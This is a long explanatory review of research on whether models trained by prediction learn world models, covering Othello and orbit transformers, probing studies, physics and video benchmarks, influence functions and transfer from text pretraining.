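Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models group boards by their legal moves, because next-token prediction directly rewards nothing else. They fine-tuned models to predict the whole board and found that many of the incorrectly predicted boards still allowed exactly the right moves. A model can get a disc's colour wrong without changing which moves are legal.

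The probe gave similar results. For pairs of different boards, the pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. All five networks scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, on both Othello and the lattice. But 0.63 is well below 1, so grouping by legal moves explains only part of the transformer's low score.

Linear probes can read almost the entire board from Othello-GPT's activations, so MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* goes too far in saying that the models do badly at inferring the overall arrangement of the pieces. A model can store a distinction and still not use it when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

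### How 7,000 unrelated tokens hide the map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to the model's design. One problem is that coordinates are divided into thousands of bins, each with its own token. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other in space, but the model starts with an unrelated random vector for each. It has to learn from the data that they are neighbours, and do the same for all the other bins.

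To test how well the orbit model released by Vafa's team represented spatial coordinates, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to its token vectors. The probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. When they plotted its output for a circular orbit, the points formed four fuzzy clouds instead of a circle. They call a poor map like this a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance.

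In experiments on simple one-dimensional waves, the quality of the map followed the formula

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. The gains from extra data slowed in larger experiments. With 7,000 bins, using longer token vectors hardly helped, while reducing the number of bins to 128 improved the map dramatically. Very wide bins, however, make the predicted positions less precise.

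Models can avoid bins by taking in and predicting the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues tried this but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, models that used ordinary numbers beat those that used bins at every dataset size.

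These models still did not use Newton's approach. When they were given up to 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) but the force less well ($R^2\approx0.9$). When Liu and colleagues gave the models only the last two positions, probes recovered the force better ($R^2\approx0.999$) than the ellipse ($R^2\approx0.9$). As the context grew from two positions to 100, the ellipse became easier to recover and the force harder.

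### Two ways to predict the next position

A planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where $GM$ (the gravitational constant times the star's mass) is also 1, moves through 0.2 radians in each time step of 0.2. If it is now at $(1, 0)$, one step ago it was at $(0.98007, -0.19867)$.

The force-based method needs only these two positions. The star is at the origin and pulls the planet towards it with acceleration

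$$\mathbf a=-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r}{\|\mathbf r\|^3}=(-1,\,0)$$

Without gravity, the planet would repeat its last step and reach $2\mathbf r_{\text{now}}-\mathbf r_{\text{before}}=(1.01993,\,0.19867)$. Gravity changes this by $\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2=(-0.04,\,0)$, so the prediction is

$$\mathbf r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\mathbf r_{\text{now}}-\mathbf r_{\text{before}}+\mathbf a\,\Delta t^2=(0.97993,\;0.19867)$$

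The true position is $(0.98007, 0.19867)$. The prediction is off by about 0.00013, which is 300 times smaller than the error without gravity. Repeating the calculation traces out the orbit, although nothing in it refers to a circle or an ellipse.

Kepler's method starts from the shape of the whole orbit. Every point on an ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

$$r+e_x x+e_y y=p$$

where $r$ is the distance from the star, $p$ sets the size of the orbit, and $(e_x, e_y)$ is a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach. The longer this vector is, the more elongated the ellipse. Three past positions are enough to solve for the three unknowns, and further positions help to average out errors. In the circular example, the fit gives $e_x=e_y=0$ and $p=1$. The planet has been moving 0.2 radians per step, so its next position is $(\cos 0.2, \sin 0.2)$, which is exactly right.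 On an elongated orbit the speed varies, but the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The predictor can measure that area from past positions, so it never needs the force or the star's mass.

Using a longer history also makes this method more robust to noise. If each recorded position has an independent random error of size $\sigma$, the expression $2\mathbf r_{\text{now}}-\mathbf r_{\text{before}}$ has an error of about $2.2\sigma$ before the gravity term is added. Liu and colleagues' models predicted better with a longer context, so training for accuracy alone would favour fitting an ellipse over computing the force.

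Liu and colleagues' success with a two-position context also depends on a simplification in their data, where $GM$, which sets the strength of the star's pull, was always 1 and the model could learn it as a constant. Otherwise, two positions aren't enough to determine the pull, because a sharply curved path and a nearly straight one could both pass through them. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied tenfold between systems, so a model would need at least three positions to estimate the pull. Shortening the original model's context to two positions would not have fixed it.

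### Is fine-tuning a fair test?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning destroys the knowledge researchers are trying to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the pretrained model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations. On 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model.

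Internò and colleagues then looked at the neurons that fine-tuning had changed most. These neurons now carried less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but as much as before about mass. The fine-tuning data was far less varied than the pretraining data, with stars of only one mass, so the model could fit it with shortcuts that don't work elsewhere.

This result is good evidence that the fine-tuned model's answers understate what the pretrained model encodes, but much weaker evidence that the pretrained model had discovered Newton's law. The probe's average error was 24.5%, its correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and it got the size of the force on Uranus wrong by about 70%. Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting models also contained a good approximation of the force, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. Any model that accurately tracks the distance to the star is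 likely to contain something that resembles the force, whether or not the model uses it. The result still suggests that Liu and colleagues' "deal breaker" was too strong, because they examined only the vectors for the input tokens, and later layers can combine these into a better map.

Even if a probe could read the force perfectly from the model's activations, that would not show that the model uses the force to predict the planet's position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) demonstrate the problem in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planning system the exact state of the cart and pole but added errors to its predictions of the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the system got worse at the task. A more direct test on the orbit models would be to change the force signal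 in the activations and check whether the predicted position shifts by the right amount. Researchers have run this kind of test on an Othello model by changing how its activations represent the discs on the board.

The direction of the force is an even simpler test, because gravity always points straight at the star. A model can get it right from the positions of the two bodies, without knowing the law of gravitation. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained a transformer with the same number of layers and bins as the original orbit model, but on far fewer orbits. They fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random directions. The ordinary model scored 0.337. The score rose to 0.544 when they used coordinates relative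 to the star and also trained the model to predict how its representation of each body would change over time. This comparison used only one pretraining run per model.

So brief fine-tuning can fail even on a task that requires only geometry. We therefore can't tell from a bad result on forces whether a model lacks Newton's law or has failed to connect the new task to what it already represents. But Vafa and colleagues used fine-tuning for a practical reason. People use large pretrained models as a starting point for new tasks, and knowledge that disappears during fine-tuning doesn't help with those tasks. The orbit model seems to partly encode the force, but that information is hard to access through fine-tuning.

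### Is failure to transfer a failure to understand?

Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. For a single planet and star, this agrees exactly with Newton's laws, and the simulations left out the forces between planets that would make the results differ. A perfect Keplerian model would therefore have had the lowest possible loss. Learning Newton's laws would not have lowered it further, yet the transformer scored poorly on the later tests because it had not learned them.

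A model's understanding can also fall between memorising positions and knowing Newton's laws. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two versions of a device that predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. One version draws a smooth curve through past observations. The other calculates where Earth and Mars are on their orbits, then the direction from Earth to Mars. Liu and colleagues' long-context models are closer to the second version because they represent the actual shape of the orbit, but what they have learned doesn't extend to questions about force.

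More accurate predictions don't always follow the laws of physics more closely, either. Christou and colleagues added a component that estimates each body's next movement from its distance and motion relative to the others. This reduced the error in predicted positions by more than two-thirds, but the planet's angular momentum, which should stay constant along an orbit, drifted more than before.

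A better test of whether prediction can teach a model Newton's laws would use data in which Kepler's laws fail, such as the motion of three heavy bodies that pull strongly on one another. Researchers can also build some of the physics into the network, as Lemos and others did in earlier work cited by Vafa and colleagues. They recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

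### What small orbit models can say about text models

Unlike the orbit model, a language model trains on text that states Newton's law outright, with worked examples, and describes dropped cups, tides and satellites as well as planets. The idea of gravity can help predict text about all of these, so learning it can lower a language model's loss in ways that it could not for a model trained only on positions. The orbit model's failure is therefore weak evidence that language models lack knowledge of physics.

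The experiments show that good predictions alone don't reveal how a model makes them, since the force method and the ellipse method both predict orbits well. The model's context length largely determined which method Liu and colleagues could find inside it. Good predictions could be just as ambiguous in language models, since there are also several ways to predict much of ordinary text. The test on o3, Claude and Gemini raises a separate difficulty, since a model that can state Newton's law may still not use it when the prompt doesn't mention force.

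## What do models trained on ordinary text know about the physical world?

A model trained on ordinary text learns about the physical world only from what people have written, including travel guides, repair manuals, physics textbooks and stories. Such text teaches models many facts, and probes suggest that they also learn roughly how colours and places are arranged relative to one another. Predicting what a particular ball, spring or pulley will do is harder. The strongest models of late 2026 do this better than earlier ones, but they still often mispredict outcomes that depend on an exact quantity.

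### Colours, directions and maps

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations of models such as BERT and GPT-2 on colour words against CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. Words for similar colours tended to have similar activations. The match was partial, and it was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

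A year later, Patel and Pavlick tested whether models could connect such words to something outside ordinary prose. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models small text grids, each with a label such as "left" for the position of a marked square. Other prompts paired numerical colour codes with colour names. The largest GPT-3 model could often apply words that had not appeared in the examples, while smaller models mostly could not. Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the grids, which made the labels wrong in their usual sense but preserved the relations between them. The largest model performed much better on the rotated grids than with randomly shuffled labels, so it was probably using those relations.

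In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places through the Llama 2 base models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe reached an $R^2$ of about 0.9 on places around the world that it had not been trained on. Similar probes recovered the years historical figures died. The results were much worse for places within New York City, with an $R^2$ below 0.5. The probes also estimated locations in a country less accurately when that whole country was left out of their training data.

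Word counts alone might produce such a map. Writers tend to mention nearby cities together, so how often two names appear in the same passage is a rough measure of distance, and enough rough distances determine a layout. In 2009, long before large language models, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the approximate positions of US cities from word statistics in newspapers. A model that learned its map this way would still have a map, but the map would be weaker evidence that the model reasons about space, because a probe could find it even if the model never used it to work out a route.

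### Keeping track of objects in a text

Unlike a map of the world, the situation in a story can change at any point, as when someone moves a key or empties a glass. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas studied how BART and T5, two models pretrained to fill in missing text, handle such changes. One set of texts described people pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and another came from text adventure games. Linear probes on the models' activations could often recover an object's current state, such as whether a beaker was empty.

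Li, Nye and Andreas also replaced some of the activations with ones from a text in which a different beaker had been emptied. The models' continuations then tended to fit the edited situation. This is stronger evidence than the maps provide, because the edit changed what the models wrote. However, both models had been fine-tuned on texts of the same kind, so the result may not be due entirely to pretraining.

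### Springs and energy

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model represents physical quantities that its prompt never mentions. They simulated three masses joined in a line by two springs and wrote the masses' positions at successive time steps as text. The prompt described the kind of system to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. At each new step, the model received the true positions of the first two masses and had to predict the position of the third. Its predictions improved as the history grew from 32 steps to 512.

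The energy of such a system has two parts:

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\tfrac12 m_i v_i^2,\qquad V=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\tfrac12 k_i\big(l_i-|x_i-x_{i+1}|\big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the kinetic energy, which depends on the masses $m_i$ and their velocities $v_i$, and $V$ is the potential energy stored in the springs, which depends on their stiffness $k_i$, natural lengths $l_i$ and the positions $x_i$. The total energy $T+V$ stays constant, while the difference $T-V$, called the Lagrangian, rises and falls as the masses oscillate.

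Song and colleagues recorded the activations just before each prediction and calculated how strongly each correlated with these quantities. Some activations correlated substantially with energy, most strongly with the Lagrangian. The correlations were strongest in the middle layers and increased with longer histories and larger Qwen3 models. Random numbers of a similar size did not produce these correlations.

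These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each layer has 5,120 activations, and the analysis reports those with the highest correlations. The total energy never changes within a run, and the analysis used 20 successful runs, so there were only 20 different values to match. Among 5,120 unrelated quantities that also stay steady within a run, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.7 by chance. A comparison with random numbers is fair only if those numbers also stay constant within each run.

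Kinetic and potential energy change over time, but both can be computed from simpler quantities. Potential energy depends on the distances between the masses, which the model can get from its prompt by subtraction. An activation that tracks how far a spring is stretched will correlate with potential energy even if the model has no general representation of energy. That activation might also help the model's prediction, since the stretch determines the force.

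Song and colleagues also estimated how much each activation contributed to the predicted digits by multiplying it by its gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the activation would alter the log-probability of those digits. In successful runs, activations that correlated more with energy also tended to contribute more. The researchers found no such pattern for the position of the third mass. In failed runs the relation with energy mostly disappeared, although most of these runs failed in the same way, with the model predicting an almost constant position.

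This makes it more likely that the model uses something related to energy, but a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Nobody altered the supposed energy signal to see whether the predicted swings grew or shrank. Song and colleagues considered doing this but did not know how to construct the right change for a quantity that varies continuously. The orbit models also contained a good approximation of the force but apparently predicted by another method.

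### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Models can form a representation from a prompt and then fail to use it. Park and colleagues arranged ordinary words on a grid and gave language models random walks across it, without describing the grid in any other way. After enough steps, the models' activations for the words took on the layout of the grid. In 2026, Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use such layouts to predict the next word and to solve a simple new task. Open models often failed even when their activations contained the layout, and the best reasoning models in the study were not reliable on the new task either. By contrast, Balcells and colleagues could change a model's predictions by editing the belief states it had formed from a prompt. So whether a model uses such a representation seems to depend on the task.

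In *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), language models estimated the mechanical advantage of pulley systems, which is how many times a system multiplies the force a person applies. Their exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the true values, and they ignored irrelevant details such as rope thickness.

In another test, the models had to choose which of two systems had the greater mechanical advantage. One worked, and the other was a collection of unconnected parts that couldn't lift anything. The models chose the working one 84% of the time, but they justified the choice by counting supporting ropes, as if both systems were connected.

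Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models may have an internal model of the pulleys that is separate from their stated reasoning. The models may instead have identified the working systems because those look more like the ones in textbooks. Robertson and Wolff inferred the internal model from the answers alone, so they can't rule this out. Their results do show that a wrong explanation is poor evidence that a model lacks the relevant information, and a right choice doesn't establish that it understands the mechanism.

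### When familiar physics gets in the way

Much of what a model has read about physics assumes the laws of the real world. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three models from earlier that year, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in worlds with different laws. In the easiest, force equaled mass times velocity instead of acceleration. The hardest changed the laws in four areas of physics.

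In the hardest world, the models made 60 numerical predictions of how much a quantity would change. They always got the direction right, but in 23 cases the size matched ordinary physics instead of the rule they had been given. A model can predict the right direction while using the wrong law. In the easiest world, for example, doubling the force on an object doubles its speed at once, whereas in the real world it doubles the rate at which the speed grows. More force makes the object faster under both laws. The study had only five trials for each combination of model and world, so the exact rate of such mistakes is uncertain.

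### Language models as simulators

Text environments also allow a direct test of prediction, in which a model reads a description of a situation and an action, then predicts the description of what happens next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this test in five environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop, and SciWorld, which sets science tasks. It measured whether the predictions were accurate and stayed consistent, how performance changed with more data and larger models, and whether the simulations helped another model to act.

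With enough training, the models learned how the environments worked, and they improved predictably with data and size. Checking actions with a simulator improved GPT-4o's performance on WebShop by 5.5%. Giving a model this kind of training before reinforcement learning improved its performance on SciWorld by 15%. The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training data covered. The taxi models trained only on shortest routes had a similar weakness, because their data included no examples of what follows a wrong turn.

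These results show that a model can learn to simulate a text environment through next-token prediction when its training data consist of actions and their consequences. They are weaker evidence of what a model learns from ordinary web text, which records actions and consequences less completely.

### Spotting impossible events in videos

Most recent tests of physical intuition use images or video. A multimodal language model usually has three parts: a vision encoder that turns images into activations, a small network that converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Developers train the combination on images paired with text. A test on video therefore measures more than what the language model learned from text alone, and a failure can arise in any of the three parts.

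GRASP and IntPhys 2 are benchmarks of simulated videos in which some events are impossible. A ball might hang in mid-air, or disappear behind an obstacle and never come out. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido et al., 2025) arranges its videos in groups of four to remove simple clues. In one group, a ball rolls down a path that may contain a brick. The ball should change course if there is a brick and roll straight on if there isn't. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of motion looks odd.

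The multimodal models of 2025 scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The best model on IntPhys 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, while people scored 96.4%. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) reports that on GRASP, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 53.7% and the largest open models scored at most 54%, against about 80% for people. One of the open models, Qwen 2.5 VL, averaged 99.7% on GRASP's questions about colour, shape and movement when it used the best method of answering, so poor visual recognition does not explain the low scores.

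Ballout and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish videos of possible events from videos of impossible ones. On GRASP, the vision encoder's activations contained useful cues that the language model did not use effectively, so the difficulty seems to lie at least partly in connecting vision to language. However, the probes had a hidden layer and were trained on videos from the same 16 simulated scenes as the test videos, so they may have learned cues that apply only to those scenes. On IntPhys 2, probes of both the vision encoder and the language model performed at chance, so they found no such cues in either.

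Newer open models had not solved these benchmarks by mid-2026. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked four of them directly whether each event was possible, and all four scored between 48% and 50% on both benchmarks. This may be partly because training videos almost always show possible events, so models learn to expect them. One of the four called most events plausible whatever the video showed. Giving the models descriptions of the events and relevant physical rules raised the best GRASP score to 58%.

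### What the models of late 2026 can predict

Newer tests show that the leading models have improved but still struggle with quantities. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) gave 30 models still pictures of chain reactions made of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. A physics simulator determined which people in each picture would die when someone pushed the first ball. The 854 pictures came in pairs that differed slightly in one measurement, which determined whether one person died.

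In one pair of pictures, a small ball drops into a bucket at one end of a seesaw, above a person lying on the ground. If the counterweight at the other end is 1.25 grid squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the seesaw comes down on the person. If the counterweight is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip. Claude Opus 5.5 described a plausible chain of events but was wrong in both cases about whether the seesaw would hit the person.

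Ferrara also posed each question with hints. The last hint gave the deciding calculation and the numbers it needed. For the seesaw, the calculation was to compare the turning effect of the ball with that of the empty seesaw, about 1.85. The table compares four models with no hints and with all the hints. A model that always gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair scores 50% on the deciding person and 0% on getting both pictures completely right.

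| Accuracy (%) | Deciding person, no hints | Deciding person, all hints | Both pictures, no hints | Both pictures, all hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 75 | 81 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 80 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61 | 85 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 59 | 88 | 13 | 49 |

The two GPT-6 models got both pictures in a pair right about three times as often as the earlier GPT-5.6-Sol, so models are improving at this quickly. They still gave at least one wrong answer in 60% of pairs. Without hints, three Claude models did hardly any better when given exact coordinates instead of a picture, which suggests that misreading the image was not the main problem. A hint that only pointed to the deciding step also helped little in most cases.

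Ferrara concludes that the models can use the deciding quantity but don't produce it on their own. But besides a method, the final hint gave them information that a still picture can't show, such as how fast a ball would be moving when it reached a ledge. Without the hint, a model had to estimate that speed from the slope and the rules, and the experiment did not measure how well the models could do this. The Claude models also had no tools, so they could not write a program to simulate the scene. Ferrara did not test people, who might also find many of these pictures difficult.

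Results on video are similar. In *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about real and AI-generated videos. Claude Opus 5.5 put shuffled frames in the right order 91% of the time, up from 52% for Opus 4.6. When it saw only the start of a video and had to choose what happened next, it scored 59%, up from 48%. GPT-6 Sol scored 83% on ordering and 47% on prediction. Some wrong options differed from the right one only in degree, such as whether an object stopped before a certain point or exactly at it.

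Models can also use remembered facts in place of observation. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for numerical estimates on more than 3,300 combinations of video and text, and found that the models relied more on what they remembered from pretraining than on what they were shown. A model that knows roughly how large a car is can give a sensible answer without measuring the one in the video.

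In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked models to match sounds to videos. Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched materials to sounds 79% of the time in real recordings, but 58.5% of the time in artificial clips that differed only in the material. The researchers suspect that the model recalls how familiar objects usually sound. Across all the tests of this type, it averaged 65.3%, compared with 94.8% for people. In a harder test, sounds described how three cups moved, and the model had to say where a hidden ball ended up. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8%, no better than guessing, while people scored 84.4%.

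### Models trained to predict video

If text leaves out too much physical detail, training on video might help. V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 learn to predict hidden parts of a video using JEPA, LeCun's alternative to token prediction. Researchers can test such a model without asking it questions, by measuring its prediction error as it processes a video. If the error is larger for an impossible event than for a matching possible one, the model has told the two apart. Psychologists test infants similarly, by measuring how long they look at a surprising event.

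Video models have a real advantage over Gemini models on tests of physical understanding, but it is smaller than it first appeared. On the original IntPhys benchmark, V-JEPA scored 98% and V-JEPA 2 scored 87%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 56%. On IntPhys 2, which has much more complex scenes, Bordes and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, only about two points above Gemini 2.5 Flash. Villar-Corrales and colleagues later reported that the way the original IntPhys videos were rendered gave models a shortcut. On their rebuilt version, the best models they tested, including V-JEPA 2, scored about 71%.

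Probes detect somewhat more information than these scores suggest. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of video generators and video encoders could distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with roughly 55% to 68% accuracy. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input did no better than chance, so the generators must have computed the useful information themselves.

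A model can predict physical outcomes about as accurately as people while using a different method. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), V-JEPA 2 was 73.2% accurate, compared with 74.2% for people. But it disagreed with people on 26.4% of judgments, while people disagreed with each other on only 4.8%. It was 11.8 percentage points more accurate than people on scenes with linked objects and 10.5 points less accurate on dominoes. The researchers think it relies more on statistical regularities in how scenes look than on simulating what will happen, which would explain why it does poorly on chain reactions.

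## Where do procedural skills come from, and do they carry over to engineering?

To predict which way a seesaw will tip, you have to know what a turning force is, multiply each weight by its distance from the pivot, and compare the results. A model can hardly give a fact like the height of Mount Everest unless it has read it somewhere. But a person who has learned a procedure, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, can apply it to points that no textbook contains. A model might answer slope questions in the same way, or it might recall similar worked examples and adjust them. Engineers depend on procedures, so a model that could only recall examples would be little use for new designs.

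### Tracing answers back to documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of both kinds of knowledge in the pretraining data of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer depends on a particular training document. The exact way to find out would be to remove the document, retrain the model and check how much less probable the answer has become. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents, so influence functions replace the retraining with a calculation on the finished model:

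$$I(z,q)=\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(z)$ lists how a small change to each weight would alter the loss on document $z$, and $\nabla L(q)$ does the same for the answer $q$. The score is positive if the same changes would lower both losses. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how fast that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Suppose a model had only two weights, with gradients of (1, 2) for the answer and (3, −1) for the document. If the training loss rose equally fast for both weights, the score would be 3 − 2 = 1. If it rose ten times as fast for the second weight, the second term would be divided by ten, and the score would be 3 − 0.2 = 2.8.

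For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) made this practical for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. But ranking all the pretraining data for one answer still takes about as much computing as pretraining, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample of 5 million passages, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions, which covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes, and linear equations.

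Passages that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern held for three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task. It was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, though some of the correlation did come from how the steps were laid out. For all 20 slope questions with the larger model, and 16 of 20 with the smaller, the 100 highest-ranked passages included some that show how to calculate a slope. One contained a JavaScript function that takes any two points and returns the equation of the line through them.

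Ruis and colleagues found the answer to factual questions among the 500 highest-ranked passages 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They found the answer to mathematical questions there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

This absence is informative only if the sample contained the answers. A search of part of the sample found at least one of the steps for 13 of the 20 sums, in passages that did not rank highly. It found only three steps in total for slopes and linear equations, so the low ranking of answers is good evidence for arithmetic but weak evidence for the other two tasks. The sample was also a small part of the pretraining data. If the models relied on rare passages outside it, the highest-ranked passages inside it could be fairly unimportant. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the passages they found were so relevant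 and the correlations so consistent.

### Can influence functions be trusted?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this partly to the approximations and partly to how influence is defined, because a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. Ruis and colleagues had tested the method on fine-tuning data and found that removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. They could not run the same test on pretraining data.

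*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions on small GPT-2-type models. The researchers removed every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical construction, trained a second model without those sentences, and confirmed which test items it now got wrong. They then checked whether influence functions on the model trained on all the sentences pointed to the removed ones. With their largest model, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the right construction for phrases like "there are few cars". For agreement between words like "boy" and "himself", at most 30% did, compared with 100% for an ordinary keyword search.

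Facts were harder still. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. This problem may have led Ruis and colleagues to miss passages that mattered, but it can't have inflated their factual results from the Cohere models, because they counted a passage only if it contained the full answer. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test mathematical procedures, and their models were tiny by comparison, so the finding about slopes has had no direct replication.

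*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reached a broadly similar conclusion with a different method. It compared the output probabilities of the Pythia models with how often related phrases occur together in their pretraining data. In larger models, answers to factual questions followed those frequencies more closely, while translations and mathematical reasoning were more novel. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence functions and found that hard math and programming problems were especially useful for mathematical reasoning, but it examined fine-tuning data rather than pretraining data.

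### Teaching a procedure on purpose

Researchers can avoid influence functions by adding a procedure to the training data and testing for it afterwards. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on data that included artificial mathematics problems with solutions of at most ten steps. The model did much better on such problems than the same model trained without them. It also solved some problems that were longer than any in its training data, including one for which it wrote the best possible solution in 11 steps. That is only one step longer than the solutions in the training data, but it means the model couldn't have copied a complete solution from them.

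People often write about procedures without carrying them out. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to perform a procedure from its description. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on short Python functions that combine arithmetic with loops and conditions. The training data contained both code and worked examples for 100 functions, but only code for another 100. The researchers then gave the models the name of a function from the second group, without its code, and asked for its output on a given number.

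Training on the code alone taught the models little or nothing about running it. A 14-billion-parameter model that had first trained on functions that came with worked examples answered 37% of questions correctly about functions it had only read. Reading one function's code could then teach as much as 100 worked examples of that function. The models still did better with the code in the prompt, and they learned more from code than from the same procedure in English.

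These models had already been post-trained, and fine-tuning on a few hundred functions is very different from pretraining on the web. Still, the result suggests that manuals alone would teach a model engineering poorly. Manuals may be much more useful alongside text that shows people following similar instructions and getting results, and the web has plenty of both.

### From text to images and proteins

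If pretraining on text teaches general procedures, such as copying a pattern or combining distant pieces of information, those procedures might also work on other kinds of data. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (2021). They froze the attention and feedforward layers, which do nearly all of the computing, and trained only the input and output layers and a few small components, which made up 0.086% of the weights for one image task. The mostly frozen model matched transformers trained entirely on the new task in seven tests, including classifying images, evaluating nested lists of operations and predicting how proteins fold. On the protein test it scored 12.7%, compared with 9% for the fully trained transformer and 9.3% for a frozen one with random weights.

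The comparison turned out to be unfair. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, noticed that the original experiments used almost the same learning rate throughout, meaning the size of each step in gradient descent. It happened to be just below the point at which training all the weights breaks down. They repeated four of the tests with the best learning rate for each condition:

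| Accuracy (%) | Lists of operations | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Photographs, one pixel at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| All weights trained, random start | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| All weights trained, pretrained on text | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

The frozen models did worse than the fully trained ones in every comparison, so the claim that an almost unchanged GPT-2 could process images was wrong. Pretraining on text still helped every frozen model. When Rothermel and colleagues trained all the weights, pretraining helped clearly with the photographs shown one pixel at a time, slightly with the digits, and not at all with the other two tasks. What GPT-2 learned from text helped with other tasks, but unevenly and much less than it first appeared.

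### Patterns and simple control

Larger models can also work on such data from a prompt, without further training. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested models on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver must apply to a new grid. Given the grids as digits, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800 puzzles. This was more than some programs designed for the purpose, but fewer than the 130 solved by a brute-force search through hand-written grid operations.

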